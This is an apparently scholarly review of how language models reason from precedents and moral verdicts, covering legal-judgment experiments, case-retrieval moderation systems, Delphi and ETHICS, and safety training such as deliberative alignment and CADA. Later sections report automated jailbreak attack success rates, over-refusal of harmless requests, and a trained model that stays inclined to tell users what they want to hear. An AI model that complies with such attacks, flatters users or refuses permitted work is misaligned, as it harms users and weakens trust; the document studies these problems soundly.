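On one view, the models did what judges are supposed to do. A defendant's likeable character was no reason to reverse the lower court's decision, and the judges did not give it as a reason in their opinions. The war crimes appeal in effect tested whether an irrelevant change would affect the decision, like moving the wife's request about her husband's phone from Monday to Tuesday. Unlike the judges as a group, GPT-4o passed this test.

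A judge can also follow the law strictly without thinking it is right. In a 2025 discussion of *Judge AI* with Rapoport, a law professor, the bankruptcy judge Norton said that if binding law forced her to create a bad precedent, she would "hold my nose and do it". She might then add a footnote saying she disliked the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. An AI system could likewise apply a policy while reporting that the policy produces a bad result.

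The opposing view is that the models have failed to learn when a judge should depart from a rule. Posner and Saran ask whether following the law more accurately made GPT-4o a better or worse judge. They argue that human judges can avoid results that are bad morally, socially or as policy. They also point out that GPT-4o decided as the students did, and few people would consider students better judges than the professionals.

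The comparison with students is weak evidence. Students lack experience, but they may have handled this case better. Nobody has shown that the judges who favoured the sympathetic defendant reached a fairer result. To test whether a model can recognise a justified exception, researchers need a case with a fact that justifies one, such as the husband being unconscious after taking unknown pills.

Katz and Zamir's cases, in which law and justice conflict, come closer to such a test and provide the best support for the claim that models fail. An assistant that behaved like their models might refuse to search the unconscious husband's messages if it was prompted to follow the board's holdings, and might ignore his privacy in other cases if it was prompted to do what is right. But the way people balance law and justice is not necessarily the correct standard. Katz proposes evaluating such decisions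 for accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness.

In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr describe three kinds of dispute that leave even a committed formalist without an answer. Technology or social change may create facts that nobody foresaw when the law was made, a standard may be too imprecise to settle the case, or the judge may have to weigh values that have no common scale. Alston and Lehr argue that judgment in these cases cannot be reduced to computation. The car accident experiment does not test that claim, because its designers had a correct answer for each version.

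### Where the formalism comes from

The case law in models' pretraining data could explain the results. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, without access to the motives behind it. In the war crimes appeal, the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and did not mention the defendant's character, so training with those reasons might teach a model a rule that the judges endorsed but did not follow. A model trained on only the facts and verdicts could instead learn the judges' preference for the sympathetic defendant.

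Later training could produce the same behaviour, because developers train models to follow instructions and to avoid treating people differently because of irrelevant characteristics. A model with that training might ignore a defendant's personal qualities even if its training data contained very little case law. Rizner suggests that different normative guardrails may explain the differences in contract advice. All five models were probably trained on many of the same kinds of contract judgments, so these alone are unlikely to explain a range from 3.9% to 100%. But the developers do not use identical data, so differences in pretraining remain a possible explanation.

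The prompt could also explain why Posner and Saran's model followed precedent. It included the relevant statute and precedent along with the case, so the model could follow the precedent without having learned anything from earlier judgments. Katz and Zamir changed the basis of their models' decisions by changing an instruction. This shows that the prompt has a large effect, but it doesn't explain why the models respond to it so rigidly.

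These experiments cannot distinguish between the three explanations because the researchers tested finished commercial models and could change only the prompt. In a better experiment, researchers would train two models on the same data, but leave court decisions out of the data for one of them. They would test both models before and after the later stages of training, with and without the precedent in the prompt. This is possible, at least for smaller models, with open collections such as the Common Pile, where court decisions are labeled as a separate source.

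Researchers can partly separate the effect of the prompt from that of a model's background knowledge without training a model. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time. When the researchers withheld the rest of the contract, the models' accuracy fell. When they rewrote the contract to favour the other side, the predictions changed to match.

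Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the language of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. The models could have learned those general expectations from contracts, court decisions, business writing or later training.

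## Giving a model past decisions when it decides

When a developer puts past decisions in the prompt rather than training on them, anyone can check which decisions the model was given. Researchers can also change one precedent and see whether the verdict changes, which is much harder with cases the model was trained on. Some developers write a fixed set of illustrative cases into a safety prompt, as Jin and colleagues did. A retrieval system instead picks different cases for each request from a large collection.

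### Building the collection

Feng and colleagues proposed four steps for building such a collection, which they call a case repository. They used requests for legal advice as their example.

1. Collect seed cases. The team gathered 33 realistic questions, many from a Reddit forum about legal problems. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that runs advertisements and sells user data asks what its legal strategy should be.
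2. Ask experts which facts matter. For the game company, lawyers wanted to know whether children play the games and whether the advertisers also collect data.
3. Generate variations. GPT-4 rewrites a seed case along one of these dimensions. In three versions of the game case, the advertisers collect no data, collect it for themselves, or share it with the company.
4. Ask the public. Crowd workers rate five possible responses to each case for appropriateness and potential harm. They can also correct variations that make no sense.

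The third step resembles HYPO's method of altering a dispute along one dimension. It could produce near-miss cases, but nobody knows which variations change the right response until the public has judged them. The University of Washington project page announces a pilot of this public judging but gives no results, and it describes repositories as a supplement to written principles. A poster from the university lists requests unlike any existing case as a problem the team still had to solve.

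*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) describes workshops with 20 legal experts, 12 of them attorneys. Each expert picked a few cases and chose among seven kinds of response, from a bare warning to a recommended course of action. Their discussions produced 25 dimensions in four groups: the user, the question, the AI's abilities, and the effects on the user and other people.

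Most of the experts preferred a model to give legal information without opinions on the user's own situation. For example, it could explain that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but should not judge whether someone who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking had broken that law. Several wanted the model to ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does in a first meeting. Otherwise, the experts agreed little on how a model should respond. Those who used AI more were more open to tailored advice.

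These lawyers drew up a common list of considerations but then disagreed about the cases, unlike the National Commission's members, who had agreed on cases but disagreed about principles. A list is easier to agree on than verdicts, because anyone can add a consideration without settling how much weight it deserves. A repository has to get those weights from verdicts, so where experts disagree, someone must decide whether to record a majority view, several views or none.

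Chatbot developers have not waited for agreement. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) examined 23 chatbots released since 2023 and described a shift from avoiding legal advice to giving it. The workshop experts had most wanted chatbots to ask for relevant facts, but attorneys who reviewed a sample of the study's conversations found that chatbots had failed to do so.

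### Case law grounding

Two members of the Washington team tested whether past decisions help people and models decide new cases. The method that Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, describe has three steps:

1. Retrieval: software turns the text of each case into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. Selection: a person or a language model marks each of the 15 as a precedent that applies or one that does not.
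3. Decision: the most common outcome among the selected precedents becomes the decision. The closest case breaks a tie, and also decides if nobody selected any precedent.

The precedents are binding in the sense that whoever selects them cannot then overrule the vote.

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, as judged by two groups of raters. One group had seen toxic content online without being its target, and the other had also been targeted. The researchers recruited 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers to match these communities and groups. Some participants worked from past cases and others from written guidelines, either the community's published rules or instructions for rating toxicity. GPT-4 Turbo did the same tasks both ways.

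The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with past cases than with guidelines.

| Whose decisions | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic content | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had also been targeted | +19.1 | +20.8 |

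"Accurate" here means matching the group's own decisions. For Reddit, the correct answer was what the moderators had done with the comment, and for toxicity it was the group's average rating. The gains are evidence of consistency with a group, but they don't show whether the group decides well.

Some of the human results also rest on very few comments. Participants judged comments in batches of ten, and r/Coronavirus had only one batch.

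Users of r/AmItheAsshole judge one another's personal conflicts, but the task in this study was only to moderate the comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that past cases helped less on this subreddit because its moderators were lenient even with doubtful comments.

The participants who worked from past cases also gave their own decision, which could depart from the precedents they had just selected. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In r/AmItheAsshole the result was reversed, and the free decisions were 20.0 points more accurate.

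People evidently did not always follow the precedents they had marked as applicable. A vote can also cancel out an occasional careless selection, but a single free decision has no such safeguard. However, Chen and Zhang compared each version only with the guidelines, not with the other version, so the advantage of binding precedents is less certain than the contrast suggests. They did not test a free version with the model because 15 precedents would not fit in its prompt. Current models could easily read all 15, so this test is now possible.

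### Selecting precedents or copying them

The second step is the only one that calls for judgment about the new case. Its contribution can be measured by comparing the method with a nearest-neighbour rule, which skips selection and lets all the retrieved cases vote. Chen and Zhang plot this rule's accuracy as a reference line, but they report no test of whether selection beats it. They report gains of 20.8 to 32.9 points over written guidelines, but a program that copied the verdicts of similar cases might have achieved much of that. Only gains above the nearest-neighbour line could be evidence of reasoning about which precedents apply.

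GPT-4 Turbo had access to each past decision while judging whether the case was relevant, so it could have reached a decision on the new comment first and then picked precedents that supported that decision. Hiding the past decisions until the model had selected the relevant cases would rule this out.

Copying past decisions can work well. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that makes its final decisions without a language model. A model called NoteCap first describes each post in a fixed format that includes the topic, main claim and most suspicious phrases. The system then retrieves the 16 most similar posts from a library of 40,000. Each one that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for the verdict it received, and the verdict with the most votes wins. If no past post is similar enough,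 a human moderator decides.

The test used posts about hostility between men and women that moderators had sorted into four risk levels. The system's precision (the share of posts it put at a level that belonged there) averaged 84.6%, and its recall (the share of posts belonging at a level that it put there) averaged 83.9%. A language model given the written policy but no cases averaged about 50% on both.

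A revised policy with new exceptions then changed the correct level for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. After the researchers updated the verdicts in the library, the voting system still averaged about 83% on both measures. A fine-tuned model fell from about 77% to 65%. Retraining it on the revised verdicts would probably close some of the gap, but the main attraction of retrieval is that it doesn't require retraining.

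People still did most of the judging. Moderators had decided every case in the library under both policies, and NoteCap had learned from 100,000 annotated posts which parts of a post to keep. The vote works when someone has already brought out the relevant similarities between posts. In a smaller test that sorted posts into safe and unsafe, the system recognised 88.0% of the safe posts using NoteCap's descriptions and 68.8% using the raw text.

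A vote of similar cases is least reliable on near misses. The wife whose husband has broken his glasses uses almost the same words as the wife who suspects an affair, so the system would retrieve the phone case and copy its refusal. It could also overlook the phone case when a landlord asks about steaming open a tenant's letters, because the two requests share few words.

### Written rules and precedents together

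Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, measured what past decisions add when a moderation model already has every rule. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that return choices and probabilities instead of text. The models had to name the rule a post broke or answer that it broke none, first with the rules alone and then with the five most similar past decisions added.

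| Share of exact answers that were correct | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 6.2% | 15.5% |

In both Reddit tests, always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. Jev's score on the Reddit test set rose from just below 50% to just above it. The 22-point gain on Facebook's policy is more impressive, because the model had to choose among 41 kinds of violation.

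In one variation, Mazzoni and Failla removed Facebook's written policies and replaced their names in the past decisions with arbitrary codes. Jev scored 52.5%, slightly more than the 50.9% it scored with the real names. It could match a post to the code attached to similar posts without knowing what the code stood for. It may still have worked out from the examples what each group of posts had in common, but the result suggests it didn't need the policy's own concepts to score that well.

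Reasons also added little in a study of images. Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, asked models whether pictures broke any of 11 policies, on subjects such as violence, spam and health. GPT-4o's F1 score was 58.4 with all the policies in its prompt and 72.6 with relevant precedents, each of which came with a policy and a rationale. When the researchers tested one policy at a time, it scored 71.2 without precedents and 77.1 with them. Precedents added 14 points when the model had to find the right policy but only six when it already had it, so much of their value came from pointing to the rule that applied.

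In a separate test with LLaVA, an open model, leaving out the rationales lowered the score by 1.6 points. In Horty's reason model, a stated reason adds information only if it picks out some of the relevant facts and leaves out others. A model wrote the rationales in LLaVA's precedents to explain its own answers, and many of them may only have described the picture.

### Changing the verdict and the facts separately

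The clearest evidence on copying past decisions comes from an experiment on refunds and insurance claims. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a written policy, a request and three past cases. They used 65 requests, each of which the model had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. In one, a customer wants a refund for a game after three hours of play because an update removed an advertised feature. The policy guarantees refunds only for less than two hours of play and leaves other requests to discretion.

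The past cases were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. The changes made the case stronger in one set, for example by reducing the playing time to under two hours, and weaker in the other, for example by adding a ban for cheating. The researchers marked all three cases as approved, marked all three as denied, or left the decisions out. The table shows how often the model approved new requests. With no past cases, it approved 55.1% of them.

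| Decision recorded in the past cases | Past cases stronger than the request | Past cases weaker than the request |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Denied | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from "denied" to "approved" raised approval by 41.7 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same effect, at 32.7 points.

Part of this pattern is good legal reasoning. If a weaker request succeeded, the new one should succeed too (an a fortiori argument), and the model approved most often in that situation. If a stronger request failed, the new one should also fail, and the model almost always denied it.

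The bottom right figure is much harder to justify. Denying a weaker request does not settle a stronger one, and a judge would treat the case of the customer caught cheating as different from the new one. Yet recording those weaker cases as denied cut approval of the new request from 59.2% to 28.7%. The model had the policy and all the facts it needed to tell the cases apart, but in many of these decisions it apparently copied the earlier verdict.

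In the middle row, the past cases had no recorded decisions, so the model had no precedent to follow, but it still approved a request much less often when the request appeared beside stronger ones. To check whether the comparison drew attention to real defects, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. Placing stronger requests alongside lowered approval by 24.6 points on requests that the people would approve and by 23.3 points on those they would deny, so the effect was not just a correction of lenient decisions.

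Copying increased when the past cases closely resembled the new request. Switching the past decisions moved approval by 42.7 points when the cases were near-copies of the request, but by only 9.0 points when they were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5 on a set of invented policies. All of these figures come from small, inexpensive models, and the large effects appeared on close calls. A stronger model might be better at distinguishing between cases, but close calls are where a developer most wants help from precedent.

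A model that copies verdicts will also copy mistakes. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, which shifted new decisions 18.3 points toward the errors. When they reversed the cases the system was most likely to retrieve, the shift was 40.2 points. They then had a second model decide each retrieved case from its facts, and showed the new verdict in place of the stored one. This reduced the shift to less than ten points, but the method missed a target they had set in advance for another measure, partly because the second model made errors too. The method also replaces the community's recorded judgment with a model's, which removes some of the reason for consulting past decisions.

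## Training on everyday moral verdicts

In 2020 and 2021, three projects trained models on thousands of everyday moral verdicts, nearly all without reasons, rather than having a system retrieve a handful of past cases for each decision. Those models are very old by current standards. But the researchers tested them on altered or filtered cases as well as ordinary ones, so the results show where training on verdicts carried over to new situations and where it failed.

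### Votes on real quarrels

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes from r/AmItheAsshole for *Scruples*, along with 626,714 verdicts from commenters. Commenters can blame the author, the other person, everybody or nobody, or ask for more information. In one anecdote, the author told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and closed the door before he could speak. A friend thought this was rude, but all seven commenters who voted blamed the salesperson.

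Because commenters often disagree, the researchers fine-tuned two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict how the votes would divide. They also built versions that separately estimated how divided the community was and how uncertain the model's prediction was. Otherwise, a prediction of 50% could mean either that half the voters would blame the author, or that all of them would agree but the model couldn't predict which way.

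The best model had an F1 score of 30.5 at picking the most common verdict, compared with 49.0 for people. The researchers estimated that someone who knew exactly how the community divides on each anecdote would score 70.7. They also made an easier set of 10,000 pairs of short actions, and crowd workers picked the less ethical action in each pair. On this set, the best model scored 78.3 and people scored 80.4.

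Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models could learn basic ethical judgments and struggled mainly with complicated stories. But the pairs were also easier to guess from vocabulary. A simple classifier that used only words and short phrases scored 64.3 on them, while guessing would score about 50. Actions with the verb "ruining" were the worse action in the pair in 92 of 110 appearances, and actions with "ordering" were the better one in 31 of 34. A model can learn from these patterns that ruining things is bad without learning when it is excusable.

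### Clear cases and a filtered test

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) avoided divisive cases in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Their data set, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and common-sense morality. Crowd workers wrote most of the examples, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers dropped those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from Reddit, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. The labels assume ordinary circumstances, so breaking into a building counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

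Many examples come in groups that differ by a few words, much like near-miss cases. If someone asks "Could you walk my dog now?", saying that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago is a reasonable excuse, but saying that the neighbours don't walk theirs is not. On justice, duties and virtues, a model gets credit only if it classifies every example in a group correctly.

The researchers also built a harder test with adversarial filtering, which tries to remove examples whose wording gives the answer away. The table shows accuracy on common-sense morality, where random guessing would score 50%.

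| Model | Ordinary test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings, ignoring word order | 62.9% | 44.0% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 86.5% | 48.7% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned | 85.1% | 59.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 90.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt | 73.3% | 66.0% |

On the ordinary test, BERT-base seemed to have learned a good deal of common-sense morality, but on the filtered test it did no better than chance. Part of the drop comes from the filtering itself, which tends to keep examples that are hard for models. GPT-3, which was not fine-tuned on the verdicts, lost only seven points and overtook every fine-tuned model. It was also far larger than the others, which may explain some of its advantage. Still, we would expect this result if fine-tuning had taught the smaller models cues specific to the data set.

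GPT-3 did much worse than the best fine-tuned models on the grouped examples. ALBERT-xxlarge got 59.9% of the justice groups right on the ordinary test and 38.2% on the filtered one. If its errors were independent, it classified about 88% of individual examples correctly on the ordinary test and 79% on the filtered one.

Irrelevant details also changed the models' answers. For the part of ETHICS about well-being, RoBERTa-large learned to score how pleasant a situation is. It gave 15.2 to winning $100,000, 14.9 to winning $101,000 and 11.5 to winning $101,101. A half-full cup scored 0.2, and a half-empty one scored −1.7.

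### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The largest of the three projects was Delphi, a model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on about 1.7 million examples, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Most of the examples came from a data set in which crowd workers read situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories, then wrote rules of thumb, such as that running the blender at 5am is rude. The rest came from ETHICS, social media posts labelled for offensiveness, a collection of short moral stories, and a small set of comparisons from *Scruples*.

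The figure of 1.7 million overstates the number of separate judgments because the researchers rewrote many of them in several forms. One entry, about Mike going to a boxing gym after failing a test, appears as both a statement and a question. Each is given on its own, with his situation, and with both his situation and his intention.

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi by fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter model that others had already trained on common-sense questions. Delphi gives each situation a label (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". On new examples from the Norm Bank, crowd workers accepted 92.8% of Delphi's phrases, compared with 82.8% of GPT-3's when its prompt included 30 examples. Delphi chose the right label 80.4% of the time.

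The researchers then tried three kinds of transfer:

- They wrote 259 situations by adding or changing context. Delphi judged 88.7% of them correctly, and GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.
- They trained Delphi on 100 examples from each part of ETHICS and did the same with the model it was built from. On the filtered tests, Delphi scored 43.3% on justice against 36.3%, 31.0% on duties against 17.5%, and 18.2% on virtues against 14.2%.
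- They trained both models on 100 examples of hate speech. On similar examples Delphi had no advantage. On later sets that people had made deliberately harder, its F1 was 67.6 and the other model's was 62.3.

The justice, duty and virtue tasks were not in the Norm Bank, so Delphi had learned something from the verdicts that helped with unfamiliar questions. The help was limited, since Delphi still got most of the filtered groups wrong. The hate speech result is weaker evidence of transfer because the Norm Bank included offensive posts.

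The variety of the training cases mattered more than their number. A smaller model learned more from a random 1% of the Norm Bank, which included actions with added context, than from a different 7% that contained only actions without context. The welfare networks had also learned more from a few near-miss cases than from many ordinary ones.

### When a change of wording changed the verdict

Jiang and colleagues published many of Delphi's verdicts on altered situations. The last column of the table shows whether the change should alter the verdict.

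| Original situation | Verdict | Altered situation | Verdict | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a bear | Wrong | To save a child | OK | Yes |
| Mowing the lawn late at night | Rude | If you live in the middle of nowhere | Okay | Yes |
| Ignoring my boss's call during working hours | Wrong | If I'm in a meeting | Okay | Yes |
| Practising drums at 12:15pm | Okay | At 12:30pm | Rude | No |
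| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | If others don't see it | Okay | No |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | If it creates jobs | Okay | No |

The bear and genocide cases have the same form, a bad act followed by a good purpose. The researchers suspect that Delphi sometimes approved a wrong action because the added words usually accompany good actions. A model that had learned only to approve of good purposes would judge the bear case correctly and the genocide case incorrectly. But Delphi also answered that killing a bear to please a child is wrong, although pleasing a child is usually good. So it had learned something about which purposes justify which acts, but applied it unreliably. Delphi also changed its verdict on killing a bear when the bear was described as ugly.

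The public found further errors through an online demonstration. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and the site added a disclaimer within days. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* adds that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light, which may be excusable in an emergency but not when the driver is just in a hurry.

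The researchers tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups. In 1.3% of cases, Delphi did not agree that the group has the right, most often for groups such as poor or homeless people and people from regions in conflict. When the wording changed from "has" to "should have", the rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have accurately described rights that groups are denied in practice.

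A later version, Delphi+, was also trained on verdicts about 78,131 questions from the public demonstration, many of them about gender, race and other identities. Its error rate was 0.68% on the original wording. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi+ as a step towards a hybrid system, in which principles of justice would correct what a model learns from people's verdicts. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who came to think that moral theory must draw on both principles and people's moral judgments. In Delphi+, however, concern for justice affected only the choice of questions. Crowd workers supplied the answers, and the system had no written principles that could be used to overrule them.

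### The authority of an average verdict

Even if a model predicted its annotators' verdicts perfectly, its verdicts might not be correct. In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) compare Delphi with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was very close. They think morality is not a fact that anyone can check, as the ox's weight was, so treating an average of moral verdicts as correct is a category error. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn that hostility as a norm.

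Talat and colleagues also deny that Delphi merely describes what people think, because a system that answers "it's rude" is telling someone how to behave. The user can't argue with anyone about the answer, since the crowd workers never saw the question and the model can't be held responsible. Talat and colleagues think that societies improve their morals through open disagreement, as they did over slavery, and that averaging existing verdicts leaves this out.

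In a later version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them. Treating Delphi's answers as binding would need a further argument, which they do not offer, and they oppose using Delphi for advice. Talat and colleagues had also objected that conflicting verdicts cannot yield a coherent set of norms. Jiang and colleagues answer that moral philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles.

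The comparison with a survey is only partly convincing. A survey reports how many people gave each answer to the same question. Delphi gives a single verdict, often on a situation none of its annotators considered, and does not show how many people would disagree. The models trained on *Scruples* are closer to a survey because they predict how the votes would divide.

Jiang and colleagues also mention that someone who believes in objective moral truth might hope to approach it by averaging people's judgments, as with guesses about the number of marbles in a jar. They don't commit to this view. Averaging works only if people's errors cancel out, which they won't if most annotators share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and it is their main reason for wanting a hybrid.

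Talat and colleagues point out that the annotators behind Delphi's sources were overwhelmingly white and American. This objection matters less for uncontroversial cases, since Indian annotators agreed with 93.9% of the common-sense labels in ETHICS, which left out divisive topics. For contested questions, a developer still has to decide whose verdicts count.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the project's journal paper, notes that millions of people already rely on chatbots and similar systems as decision aids. A disclaimer offers them little protection, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise usually wants to know what to do and may not care what a group of annotators would have said.

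### Newer training with reasons

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have looked more closely at why moral training generalises or fails to. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) covers three tasks: identifying which moral concern a text expresses, writing a rule of thumb, and predicting a verdict. It compares them with judging whether a text is positive or negative, which the wording usually indicates. Models fine-tuned to identify moral concerns had trouble generalising.

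The paper also introduces a measure of how much a model's success on a new situation depends on that situation's similarity to the training situations in the model's internal representations. This matters for cases that share a reason but few words, such as the requests about the husband's phone and the tenant's letters. If a model represents the two very differently, training on one may not help it much with the other.

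One possible remedy is to train models on the reasoning steps between the facts and the verdict. *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes small models on step-by-step answers to moral tasks, and reports that these tasks remain hard even for advanced models. *MoralReason* (2025) adds utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics reasoning to 680 ambiguous scenarios. After reinforcement learning on this reasoning, agreement with the chosen theory on unfamiliar scenarios rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

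These gains show that a model can learn to apply a particular moral theory to new cases. They don't show that its verdicts are better, because a model that applies utilitarianism consistently can still reach wrong verdicts. The gains alone also don't show how much the reasons contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same model on the same scenarios with only the verdicts, then compare the two versions on cases that differ by one fact.

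Current models would almost certainly handle the bear and the drums correctly, but those examples have been public since 2021 and may have been in the models' training data. Some recent models still fail on less familiar cases, as the broken iPad in Liu's study and the refund experiment showed. Those results cover few models and few kinds of case, so they can't establish how often the strongest current systems make such mistakes.

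Training can reduce this instability without improving judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for good moral arguments about dilemmas from novels such as *Les Misérables*. Software checked that the duties in each dilemma really conflicted, so that the model could not earn a reward by proposing an easy compromise. On separate tests, the trained model changed its decisions about half as often when only the presentation changed. But it became more willing to accept a question's framing, it was no less inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, and its accuracy fell. A developer who had checked only whether irrelevant changes altered the verdict would have judged the training a success.

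## Training on worked cases with reasons to shape AI conduct

A model can correctly judge that an act is wrong and still do it. Delphi only gave verdicts, but developers also need a model to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones that sound dangerous, and avoid using a manager's secrets for its own gain. Since 2024, researchers have trained models on worked examples of such conduct, with the reasoning written out. Language models wrote most of these examples, guided by rules, illustrative cases or a constitution, so the results usually combine the effects of the cases and the written principles.

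### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the main rule-based method. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety examples. It adds the relevant safety rules to each prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answers, and then removes the rules from the prompts. Fine-tuning on the resulting examples teaches the model to recall the rules and reason about them when they aren't in the prompt. A second model with access to the rules then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning.

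OpenAI's argument for this method also counts against learning from verdicts alone. Earlier methods used written rules only to label examples, so the model had to work out the standard from the labels. According to OpenAI, this takes more data and teaches the model a less accurate boundary between what it should and shouldn't answer.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model gave fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 also reasoned at length before answering, which the other models did not do by default, so the comparison doesn't show how much the rules contributed.

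Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used the method to train small open models on the safety reasoning of larger ones. The small models picked up the reasoning but applied it unreliably. Often, when a model gave an unsafe answer, more than half of its eight attempts at the same request were safe. The unsafe answers were also closer to what the model would have produced before the training. Picking the attempt that least resembled the old model's behaviour reduced successful attacks by about 28% to 35% on three tests, which suggests that some of the old behaviour had survived the training.

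### Long rules compared with short rules and cases

Jin and colleagues suspected that long lists of rules make a model rigid, and developed an alternative called case-augmented deliberative alignment (CADA). They first compared two prompts without training the models. One contained a detailed safety specification covering twelve categories of harm, and the other a few brief principles, such as respecting the law and social norms, and illustrative cases.

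The prompt with brief principles and cases made all three models safer than the prompt with detailed rules did. The rules also led the models to refuse more harmless requests, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company, possibly because of the word "eliminate". But neither prompt reliably protected the models. Under one automated attack, LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with 44% of harmful requests with no safety prompt, 78% with the detailed rules, and 72% with the principles and cases.

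The researchers then fine-tuned two models on 500 harmful requests, using three kinds of answer. The table shows how often two automated attacks succeeded afterwards.

| Answers used in training | LLaMA-3-8B, first attack | LLaMA-3-8B, second attack | Deepthought-8B, first attack | Deepthought-8B, second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| One-line refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
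| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from brief rules and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Reasoning from cases did better than reasoning from detailed rules in every column, by one to nine points. One-line refusals did better still in three of the four columns, but also made the models refuse many harmless requests. A low attack success rate can therefore come from refusing too much, and is weak evidence of judgment unless the model also answers harmless requests.

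The comparison between rules and cases is flawed because the case version also shortened the rules, and Jin and colleagues did not test the shorter rules without cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, tested short and long safety prompts, both without cases, on other models. The short prompts caused fewer needless refusals, so brevity may explain part of what Jin and colleagues attribute to cases. Brevity is less likely to explain the lower attack rates, because the longer prompts made Wang and colleagues' models safer.

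### CADA's reward and results

CADA replaces fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. For each harmful request, the model writes several answers with reasoning, guided by the brief rules and cases. Each answer receives a score *r*:

- −1 if the model complies
- between 0 and 1 if it refuses, depending on the quality of its reasoning.

The goal of training is then to maximise the average value of (*r* − *r̄*) − *βD*. Subtracting *r̄*, a running average of past scores, makes training steadier without changing which answers it favours. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the old model. The penalty *βD*, with the weight *β* set to 0.01, is meant to preserve the old model's helpfulness.

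The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B under the first attack. During preference training, the model learned to favour reasoned answers over one-line refusals.

| Training | Successful attacks | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 88.0% |
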